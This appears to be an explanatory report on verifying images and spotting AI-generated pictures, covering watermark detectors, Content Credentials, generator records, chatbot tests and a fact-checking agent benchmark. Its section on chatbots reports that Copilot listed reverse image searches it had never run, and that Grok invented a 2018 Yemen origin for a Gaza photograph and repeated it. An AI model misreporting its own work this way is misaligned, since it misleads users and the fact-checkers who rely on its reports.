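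The Intercept's *Google’s AI Detection Tool Can’t Decide* describes three incompatible answers about one picture. The first was that the picture had probably been generated or modified with Google's AI. Hours later, Gemini's response was that it was "an authentic photograph". Less than an hour after that, the response was that, based on SynthID, the picture was not made with Google's AI. Google could not reproduce the first result and did not explain the discrepancy.

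Gemini and the watermark detector are separate systems, and either can fail. Google's *How we’re bringing AI image verification to the Gemini app* explains that Gemini checks for the watermark and also uses "its own reasoning" to write a response. The second answer was almost certainly the chatbot's fault. It did not mention SynthID and described Levy Armstrong as "stoic", which fits Noem's photograph but not the picture in question.

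The contradiction between the first and third answers is harder to explain. The detector may have given a false positive the first time or missed a real mark the third time. Gemini may also have inferred an answer from the difference between the two photographs, which the reporters had uploaded together, and wrongly presented it as a SynthID result. The public could not query the detector directly in January, so outsiders could not check which had happened.

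The doctoring was never in much doubt. Noem's earlier copy showed what had changed, and Levy Armstrong's lawyer, who was at the arrest, told The Intercept that the activist had not been crying. In this case, tracing worked better than the watermark check.

In July 2026, Lead Stories identified a fault in how the Gemini chatbot checks for SynthID watermarks. Schenk's *Warning* describes a test with a picture and a video from Gemini and a photograph and a video of a real person. In each of four chats, Schenk uploaded one file, asked whether it had a SynthID watermark, then did the same with another file. Each time, Gemini gave the first file's result for the second. Gemini could therefore report a watermark in a real photograph or miss one in a generated picture, depending on the upload order.

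Colleagues reproduced the problem with other files. Google told Lead Stories on 16 July that it had released a fix worldwide, and Schenk's further tests appeared to confirm this. Gemini gave the right answer about the same files when they came first in a chat, so the watermark was not at fault. The incident casts doubt on earlier checks of several files in one chat.

In an October investigation, Full Fact (2026) found that Google's SynthID detector flagged five pictures shared by politicians as "made or edited" with AI, although the people who had posted them said they were not. Google updated the detector after the investigation. A mix-up between files in a chat would not explain the flags if the detector itself produced them.

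At least two explanations are possible. The detector may have found watermarks that were not there. Or someone may have used an AI tool for a small correction, perhaps without thinking of it as AI, and the detector correctly found the mark. The politicians' denials do not rule this out, since an aide or a phone's editing software could have made the change. Google's update suggests that at least part of the problem was in the detector.

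Another difficulty is that the phrase "made or edited" covers both a picture of a fabricated meeting and a photo of a real one with a brightened sky. A member of the public may take either flag to mean that the politician posted a fake.

A photographer had reported a similar problem to Google in February, saying that photographs developed from a camera's raw files, with local adjustments made in Adobe Lightroom, were coming back as "Generated with Google AI" (Berg, 2026). One user's report doesn't establish an error rate, but false alarms are to be expected at a large enough scale. Even at a rate of 0.1%, a million checks of real photographs would produce about 1,000 false flags.

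Checkers can avoid the chatbot's faults by using the standalone website and keeping the exact file they tested. They need other evidence, such as the photographer's original file, to guard against a false reading from the detector.

### Signed records attached to the file

Content Credentials provide more detailed evidence than a watermark. When a camera, generator or editing program saves a picture, it can attach a record of what it did, such as "created by a generative model" or "cropped". It also computes a cryptographic hash of the picture and signs the record and the hash with a secret key. Verification software checks the signature using the signer's public certificate and recomputes the hash. If anyone has changed even one pixel without adding a new signed record, the hashes no longer match.

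A valid camera record is positive evidence that a camera took the picture, which neither a pixel classifier nor a watermark such as SynthID can provide. Google has been extending these records to videos from its Pixel 8, 9 and 10 phones, according to i-SCOOP, a technology publication. But the value of this evidence depends on whether the signer is trustworthy and on what the camera was pointed at. If someone photographs an AI-generated picture on a screen, the photograph still gets a valid camera record.

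The records are also easy to lose. None of the GPT-Image-2 pictures that Ali checked had one, because X removes this metadata when a user uploads a file. A missing record is therefore normal for a picture from social media, whether it came from a phone or a generator.

Some platforms read the records or watermarks on upload and show their own label. Indicator posted more than 200 AI-generated pictures and videos on five platforms and found the labelling inconsistent. In a later round of tests in March 2026, LinkedIn, Pinterest and YouTube labelled everything made with OpenAI's models, but large gaps remained elsewhere, according to IPTC, a standards body for the news industry. So a picture without a platform's label may still be AI-generated.

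A lost record can sometimes be recovered, because the C2PA standard allows a company to keep a copy in an online database. To make that copy findable, the company can put an identification number into the picture as a watermark, which a detector reads and looks up. Or it can store a fingerprint of the picture, such as a perceptual hash, and search for the closest match.

The recovered record will fail the usual test because a recompressed copy has a different hash from the one in the record, so the checker has to compare the picture with the version in the database. If someone has since cropped the picture or pasted in another face, the record describes only the earlier version.

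### Searching the generator's own records

A company that runs a generator could store a fingerprint of every picture it produces, along with the time. Searching those fingerprints uses the same technique as reverse image search, but the index records when each picture was generated rather than where it later appeared on the web.

Suppose a forger generates the picture of firefighters in flooded Melbridge at 2:10pm and posts it at 2:30pm. At 3pm, a fact-checker runs a reverse image search and finds nothing, because no crawler has reached the post. If the generator's owner had stored a fingerprint at 2:10pm, a search of its records would immediately match the picture to an earlier copy of known origin.

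Unlike a watermark, generator records do not depend on a signal in the pixels, so a copy can match even if it contains no readable mark. They also let a checker compare when the image was generated with when the event in the caption took place.

Google says it has marked 180 billion pictures and videos. Searching a record of that many pictures with a 64-bit hash, using a threshold loose enough to find cropped copies, would produce about 9,000 accidental matches per query. A company would therefore need a longer fingerprint or a second, more careful comparison. The most careful comparison uses the picture itself, which would require the company to keep every picture its users make.

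A match in a generator's records can also mislead. If someone uploads a real photograph and asks the generator to brighten it, the company will store a fingerprint of a picture nearly identical to the photograph. Someone who wanted to discredit the photograph could point to that entry as proof that AI made it. The brightened version would also carry a watermark, which could be misused in the same way.

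To guard against this, the company should record whether the user supplied a picture, and a checker should look for a copy of the photograph that is older than the generator's record. If a news site published the photograph on Monday and the generator's record dates from Tuesday, the generator did not create the scene. Reverse image search can find that earlier date, which the company's records lack.

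A generator's output can also be checked without storing a fingerprint of each picture. *Retrosynthesis of Synthetic Media for Explainable AI Provenance Forensics* (Lin, Chang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method for generators that turn one picture into another, such as a sketch into a photograph. Before the generator runs, an encoder network slightly alters the user's picture so that a decoder network can later reconstruct the user's picture from the generator's output.

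To check a disputed picture *Q*, the company applies the decoder *D* to recover the supposed input, then sends that through the encoder *E* and the generator *G* again. It measures the difference between the result and the disputed picture:

$$\mathcal{E}=\lVert G(E(D(Q)))-Q\rVert_1$$

If the difference is below a threshold, the picture probably came from that generator. A photograph or a picture from another generator should show a larger difference after the same process. The experiments used Pix2Pix and CycleGAN, which are old and small by current standards. The method as described needs a picture as input, so it would have to change for a generator that works from a written prompt.

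### What the law requires

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to mark the output of their systems (Mantzarlis, 2025, *The Indicator Guide to AI labels*). The Act set 2 August 2026 as the start date for this duty. It is much less definite about stored records. Recital 133, which explains the duty's purpose, lists logging and fingerprints among the techniques providers may use, along with watermarks, metadata and cryptographic methods, but does not prescribe any one of them.

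Drafts of the accompanying voluntary code of practice treated fingerprinting and logging as additions to watermarks and signed metadata. So a provider could apparently comply with the marking duty without keeping records that a fact-checker could search.

Rules that require providers to offer detection tools have had limited success so far. In August 2026, Indicator looked for such tools from thirteen companies and found that seven did not appear to have a dedicated public one, seemingly in breach of their legal obligations. Of the other six companies' detectors, only one recognised all the test pictures from its company's own generator. The other five each missed at least one, even under nearly ideal conditions, where the generator was known and the detector came from the same company.

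### Privacy and open-weight models

A complete record of what people generate would be sensitive because it could include pictures of their families, medical subjects or political satire. It would be even more sensitive if the company also stored prompts and account names. Fingerprints reveal less than pictures, but anyone who already has a picture could use them to test whether it came from a particular service.

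Fact-checkers do not need most of this information. An answer such as "generated here on 3 October, from an uploaded photograph" would establish the picture's origin without identifying the user. The company would still hold the rest, and a court might order its release or someone might steal it.

The method Lin, Chang and colleagues propose avoids a central store but creates another risk, because it returns the reconstructed input to whoever submits a picture for checking. If someone had turned a private photograph into a cartoon and published only the cartoon, a stranger could submit the cartoon and get back an approximation of the photograph. A provider could instead return only the verdict.

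Checkers run by companies also raise privacy concerns. To test an unpublished photograph from a confidential source, a journalist would have to upload it to the company's server. Simons found that Google's public detector also requires users to log in with a Google, Apple or OpenAI account. A pixel classifier that runs on the journalist's own computer avoids the upload, which may sometimes justify accepting a higher error rate.

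No company's records cover open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on their own computer. The model's developer never sees the output, so it cannot store a fingerprint, and a user who controls the software can leave out the watermark and the signed record. For a picture from such a model, a pixel classifier may be the only one of these tools that can return a positive result. Classifiers work best on generators that the classifier's developers have already seen.

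## Do systems that combine search with other evidence do better?

A picture from an open-weight model may have no earlier copy, no watermark and no signed record, so a checker often has to combine several weak pieces of evidence. Many people leave this to a chatbot, uploading the picture or tagging Grok under a post on X to ask whether it is real. The chatbot can describe the picture, search the web and answer in seconds, but users can't easily tell what the answer is based on.

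### Chatbots as picture checkers

CJR's *Why AI Models Are Bad at Verifying Photos* (2025) describes a test that the Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University ran that year on seven chatbots: two versions of ChatGPT (o4-mini-high and GPT-5 Thinking), Perplexity, Grok, Gemini, Claude and Copilot. The researchers gave each chatbot ten news photographs by agency photojournalists and asked whether each one was real, where and when it was taken, and who took it. Of the 280 answers, 14 (5%) had the right place, date and photographer. GPT-5 did best, getting all three right slightly more than a quarter of the time.

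News sites had published these photographs widely, so a reverse image search would have led a fact-checker to the answers fairly quickly. Most of the chatbots instead described the picture in words, searched for those words and refined the search. Perplexity correctly identified the city, date and photographer of a picture of the 2024 floods in Valencia from a Spanish number plate and the muddy brown water. Grok picked up similar clues but gave too much weight to a T-shirt that read "Venice Beach" and answered Venice, Italy. A verbal description also fits many pictures. ChatGPT matched a kitchen wrecked by an earthquake in Morocco to one shelled in Ukraine because both had a partly collapsed ceiling.

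Every chatbot labelled at least one of the real photographs AI-generated, and o4-mini-high did so for six of the ten. GPT-5's explanation for one such verdict, on a Reuters photograph of destruction in Gaza, was that a thorough reverse search "did not find this exact image" in reputable outlets. The photograph had appeared in the press, and even a search that found no copies would have been weak evidence that it was AI-generated. Copilot's report on another photograph listed searches on Google Lens, TinEye and Yandex that had never taken place.

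In February 2026, Full Fact began testing how chatbots answer questions about claims before a correction exists, a period that the audit of Google's results by Lin and colleagues missed. Just before publishing a fact check, Full Fact's reporters put a neutral question about the claim to ChatGPT 5, Grok 4 and three Gemini models (2.5 Flash, 2.5 Pro and 3.1 Pro). They logged 39 major errors in five months. The error rate can't be calculated because Full Fact does not give the total number of questions, and some of the 39 entries cover several models at once.

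Many of the errors involved accepting AI-generated pictures as real, including one of an aeroplane window and one of Earth supposedly taken from the Artemis II spacecraft. Gemini 3.1 Pro made the opposite error when it called real footage of a 2020 market fire AI-generated. Full Fact's *Grok wrongly claims footage of Glasgow fire shows blaze in Tel Aviv* (2026) reports that Grok also called a real photograph of the Glasgow fire AI-generated.

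When the reporters asked again after the fact check was published, the chatbots often gave the right answer and cited it. All the models that had accepted the picture of the aeroplane window got it right this time, but two Gemini models still accepted the picture of Earth. A chatbot that gets a picture right may therefore have found someone else's fact check.

OpenAI and Google objected to the method. Full Fact had used developer access instead of the consumer apps, and OpenAI pointed out that the questions contained links to social media posts, not the pictures themselves. This may have mattered a good deal. One model described a picture of a political rally as "the back of a bus", which suggests that it never received the picture. Google said its consumer Gemini website consistently debunked the same claims, but Google ran that test after Full Fact contacted it, when the fact checks were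 presumably online.

In January 2026, NewsGuard tested three chatbots on videos from OpenAI's generator Sora. The Decoder reports that Grok failed to recognise 95% of them as AI-generated, ChatGPT 92.5% and Gemini 78%. Gemini recognised all five pictures from Google's generator, even after NewsGuard had removed the visible watermark, probably because it could still read the invisible one. For text claims, *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (Huo, 2026) found that chatbots mostly debunked falsehoods spread by China, Iran and Russia, but that the AI summaries above search results did worse.

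### A false earlier copy

On 2 August 2025, AFP photographer Omar al-Qattaa photographed Mariam Dawwas, an emaciated nine-year-old, in her mother's arms in Gaza City. When X users asked Grok where the picture came from, it identified the girl as Amal Hussain, a seven-year-old in Yemen, and dated the photograph to October 2018. Orsini and Mahieddine (2025), in *Grok, is that Gaza?*, report that people then accused Aymeric Caron, a French politician who had posted the picture, of spreading disinformation.

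No 2018 copy of the photograph existed, but Grok's answer had the same effect as finding one, because a photograph from 2018 could not show hunger in Gaza in 2025. Grok had probably associated the picture with well-known photographs of another starving child, much as a search engine's visual matches mix copies with lookalikes. But a search engine displays the lookalike, so the user can see it is a different girl.

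When asked again, Grok eventually acknowledged its mistake, but it repeated it the next day. Le Chat, from the French company Mistral, also placed the photograph in Yemen, although Mistral trains it partly on AFP's articles. Chatbots share much of their training material, so two of them can make the same mistake for the same reason. A more useful test than asking again or trying another chatbot is to ask for a page from 2018 that contains the photograph, and to open it.

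### Summaries above the search results

Google Lens runs a reverse image search, but its AI summaries can still be wrong. Full Fact's *Google Lens’s AI overviews shared misleading information about images* (2025) tested the summaries on frames from videos that Full Fact had already debunked. For at least ten clips, the summary did not identify the footage as inauthentic or made another false claim about it. In four cases, it repeated the claim that Full Fact had debunked. One summary placed a crowd on Dover Beach in England, when the video apparently showed a beach in Goa, India.

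Google reproduced some of the errors and attributed them to the search results, which included posts that combined the matching picture with false information. If that explanation is right, a summary can make an existing problem worse, because the audit by Lin and colleagues found that Google's exact matches repeated false claims more often than they debunked them. A summary that adopts one version also hides disagreements between pages that a reader could notice in the list of results. The summaries also changed from one search to the next, so two people who checked the same frame could get different answers.

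### An agent that investigates the event

*EviScene* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents an agent that works more like a fact-checker. The agent is a language model that chooses a tool, reads the result and decides what to do next. It receives a picture with no caption and has to judge whether the facts support or refute the situation shown.

To train and test the agent, they assembled a benchmark called EviLens, with 10,174 pictures from five sources:

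| Source of the pictures | Correct verdict | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Generated to show a documented situation | Supported | 2,073 |
| Found on the web, with a source that confirms the situation | Supported | 1,041 |
| Generated with one detail of a documented situation changed | Refuted | 3,106 |
| Generated to show an invented event with real people or organisations | Refuted | 3,067 |
| Taken from fact-checking sites | Refuted | 887 |

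Unusually for a test of this kind, a generated picture of a real event counts as supported (first row), so the agent can't succeed by recognising AI-generated pictures. It is also instructed not to reject a picture for malformed fingers or suspected AI generation.

At each step, the agent notes what the last result established and what is still unresolved, then uses one tool. It can zoom in on part of the picture, read text, search the web, search for pictures by description, run a reverse image search, open a page, or compare the picture with another. It can take at most 24 actions, including at most two reverse image searches. Its instructions are to treat search results only as leads until it has opened the page or compared the pictures, and not to treat a search without a match as proof that a picture is fake.

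The software blocks fact-checking sites, so the agent can't just look up their verdicts.

Wang and colleagues trained a small open model, Qwen3.5-9B, on 4,872 investigations done by a much larger model. They then looked for bad decisions in the small model's own investigations, had a copy of the model retry them with a hint, and trained the model to make the better decisions without the hint.

The table gives results for 1,527 test pictures. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of supported pictures that the system accepted and the share of refuted pictures that it rejected. The last column counts only correct verdicts with enough evidence to justify them.

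| System | Balanced accuracy | Correct verdict with sufficient evidence |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, from the picture alone | 75.87% | 3.67% |
| GPT-5.5 as the agent | 78.13% | 50.49% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash as the agent | 81.57% | 42.89% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, from the picture alone | 65.70% | 1.70% |
| Qwen3.5-9B as the agent, untrained | 72.34% | 42.89% |
| Qwen3.5-9B as the agent, fully trained | 79.05% | 52.26% |
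| The same without web search | 74.37% | 35.89% |
| The same without image retrieval | 74.52% | 40.01% |
| The same without page reading and image comparison | 76.55% | 46.04% |

The tools raised GPT-5.5's balanced accuracy by only about two points, but they helped it justify its verdicts much more often. This matters to editors, who need more to publish than a model's opinion. The trained agent gave about 1,199 correct verdicts and supported 798 of them with sufficient evidence, leaving about a third without it.

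### Why retrieval helps with new pictures

Wang and colleagues removed the agent's two image retrieval tools, reverse image search and searching for pictures by description. Without them, the agent reached 187 fewer correct verdicts with sufficient evidence. Because they removed both at once, the experiment does not show how much reverse image search contributed by itself.

At least 42 of these losses must have involved newly generated pictures, which presumably had no earlier copies. The full agent had justified a correct verdict for only 145 of the 289 test pictures that came from the web, so those pictures can account for at most 145 of the losses.

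Retrieval helps with generated pictures of real people, places and events because there are earlier records of those subjects, even though there are none of the picture itself. In one test case, the agent has to check a museum's supposed opening against the stage construction had actually reached. A reverse image search could supply the building's name by returning photographs of it, even without finding a copy of the generated picture. A web search for the name could then find a dated report that the building was unfinished.

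This also limits what the agent can do. The reviewers of EviLens rejected unresolved cases, so every remaining picture had evidence for or against it. A new picture of a street accident may have no such evidence. Even when there is evidence, "supported" does not mean that a camera took the picture, so a newspaper that published it as a photograph could still mislead its readers.

The trained agent rejected a fifth of the supported pictures, which would cause many false alarms in a newsroom where most pictures are genuine. Gemini 3.7 Flash judged whether the evidence was sufficient, but it had also selected decisions and reviewed corrections during the agent's training, so the agent may have learned to write explanations that this particular judge accepts.

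*WorldFact-Bench* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) is a stricter test, with 1,274 pairs of pictures. Each pair has an original and a version with one fact changed, such as a film poster that credits an actor who wasn't in the film. A system sees one picture at a time and scores only if it accepts the original and rejects the altered version. Judging from the picture alone, the best model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, got 32.2% of the test pairs right. Retrieving information helps only if the model first works out which detail to check. It raised Kimi K2.6's score from 12.9% to 26.9%, but InternVL3.5-8B's only from 8.9% to 10.1%.

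### When more evidence makes the verdict worse

Extra evidence can lower accuracy. In *XNote*, Ma, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested models on 1,088 posts from X that put a real picture in a misleading context, along with the same number of items from news articles. GPT-5 classified 83.6% correctly without web search and 79.6% with it. The accuracy of the open model LLaVA-OneVision-1.5 fell from 79.9% to 72.8% when the researchers added summaries of pages found by reverse image search. The accuracy of SNIFFER, the detector that explains its verdicts, fell from 58.3% to 56.3%. With its web search, SNIFFER detected only 24% of the misleading posts, compared with 87% of the artificial false pairs in NewsCLIPpings.

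Ma and colleagues attribute the lower scores to irrelevant and unreliable search results. They gave the open models all the summaries at once, whereas EviScene's agent has to open a page or compare pictures before it can cite them. But the test data may also have contributed. The misleading items are social media posts and the others are news articles, so a model may have been able to guess the answer from the style of the text. Adding search results could then lower the score by making the model rely less on this shortcut, which wouldn't exist in real use.

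Adding a pixel classifier can make a search-based system perform worse. Sagar, Bennamoun and colleagues (2026), in *Fact or Fake?*, built a fact-checking system that searches for evidence and then has several language models debate it. The system achieved an F1 of about 0.81 on one benchmark. F1 runs from 0 to 1, and both missed fakes and false alarms lower it. When they added the output of classifiers designed to detect manipulated images, F1 fell by 0.04 to 0.08 across the two benchmarks tested.

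The classifiers labeled pictures as real or AI-generated, while the benchmarks tested whether the picture and text together made a true claim. A "real" result can make a false caption look more credible, and an "AI-generated" result can count against a true one. Classifiers can still help a checker, but this is a good reason to keep their results separate from the verdict on the caption.

### Tools that leave the verdict to the checker

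Professional fact-checkers often use software that keeps each tool's results separate. The Verification Plugin, a Chrome extension with more than 140,000 users, collects tools from AFP's Medialab and several research groups. For a picture, it can recommend a magnifier, metadata and forensic analysis, text recognition, a location tool, a detector for AI-generated images and a reader for Content Credentials.

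*A Browser-based Open Source Assistant for Multimodal Content Verification* (Milner, Foster and colleagues, 2026) describes the plugin's assistant. When a user pastes in the address of a post or article, the assistant extracts the text, pictures and links and sends them to the relevant services. It compares the pictures with a database of images that fact-checkers have already debunked, which works like a reverse image search limited to those images. A match always leads to a debunk, which a match on the open web may not, but a new fake won't be in the database yet.

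The assistant also warns about websites and social media accounts that appear on lists of unreliable sources. It does not combine everything into one verdict.

Some evidence suggests that professionals find the assistant useful, but none shows that it makes them more accurate. In a survey of 72 people at a fact-checking conference, its average satisfaction score was 3.56 out of 5. Its most common practical problem is retrieving the material. In 2025, it failed to extract content for 31% of requests, sometimes because the address was wrong or the site denied access. Checkers can upload the picture instead.

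### Do automated explanations help people?

The plugin's users are mostly trained, but a system for the public also has to explain its answer to untrained people. In their three-country experiment, Jaidka and colleagues compared the chatbot, which is based on SNIFFER's checks, with a written explanation, a list of links to sources, and no help. All the pictures were real photographs with false captions, so the results may not apply to generated pictures.

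The chatbot slightly improved people's immediate ability to tell true claims from false ones, by about 0.07 points on a five-point scale, or 0.097 standard deviations. If the scores follow a normal distribution, a random member of the chatbot group would score higher than a random member of the control group about 53% of the time, compared with 50% if the chatbot had no effect. The written explanation and the links had no statistically significant effect on this measure.

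All three kinds of help reduced people's willingness to share false claims by nearly the same amount, so a list of links worked about as well as a conversation for that purpose.

Over the following week, the chatbot group declined relative to the control group, but the difference was not quite statistically significant across the three countries combined. In India, the decline also appeared on claims the chatbot had never discussed. This may be because people had learned to trust the chatbot's verdict instead of learning how to check a picture. Jaidka and colleagues recommend showing users the source, the original caption and the reverse image search result so that they can make the comparison themselves.

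### One fresh picture, step by step

Suppose the picture of firefighters in a boat appears on X at 2:30pm with the caption "Mill Street, Melbridge, this afternoon". By 3pm, a checker has tried several search engines, with the picture cropped and flipped, and found no copy. That makes reuse less likely, but the checker still doesn't know where the picture came from or whether it shows what the caption claims. The checker could continue as follows.

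1. **Call the fire service.** It confirms that parts of Melbridge are flooded and that boats are out. This answers whether the event is real, which comes first because people may be in danger. It does not establish that the picture shows the event.

2. **Look for a watermark and Content Credentials.** There are none. The origin question stays open, though at the rates in the earlier example of a fact-checking desk, the probability that the picture is generated falls from 33% to 15%.

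3. **Run a pixel classifier.** It flags the picture. At the error rates of the classifier ensemble in Ali's test, the probability rises to 71%. With the false-alarm rate that NewsGuard measured on war photographs, it rises only to 51%. Both figures assume that the classifier works equally well on generated pictures without a watermark. The origin question now has a tentative answer, but not one to publish.

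4. **Identify the place.** A chatbot reads a blurred shop sign as "Hale's Bakery". Most of the models in the Tow Center's test could read out-of-focus text in a protest photograph, according to CJR, so this is a reasonable use for one. The checker then finds the bakery in street-level photographs of Mill Street, with the same door and windows. This answers where the scene is set. A forger could have started from a photograph of the street, so it says little about origin.

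5. **Find another view from the same afternoon.** A traffic camera shows the bakery from noon onwards, and the water never rises above the kerb. In the picture it reaches the window sills. This answers the context question: the picture does not show Mill Street that afternoon.

6. **Check whether it could be an older photograph.** The bakery opened in October 2025, and the council has no record of another flood in the street since then. A camera therefore can't have recorded this scene. The origin question is now partly answered, since someone must have fabricated or altered the picture, but they could have added water to a real photograph.

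7. **Ask the poster for the original file.** A photograph of the dry street, or the generator's prompt, could show how the picture was made. If the poster does not reply, the checker can report that the picture is fake and probably involved AI, but not that a generator made all of it.

At step 5, the checker could have confirmed the scene despite the classifier's flag if the traffic camera had shown the same boat in equally deep water. The original file would still matter, because someone might have used AI to sharpen a real photograph.
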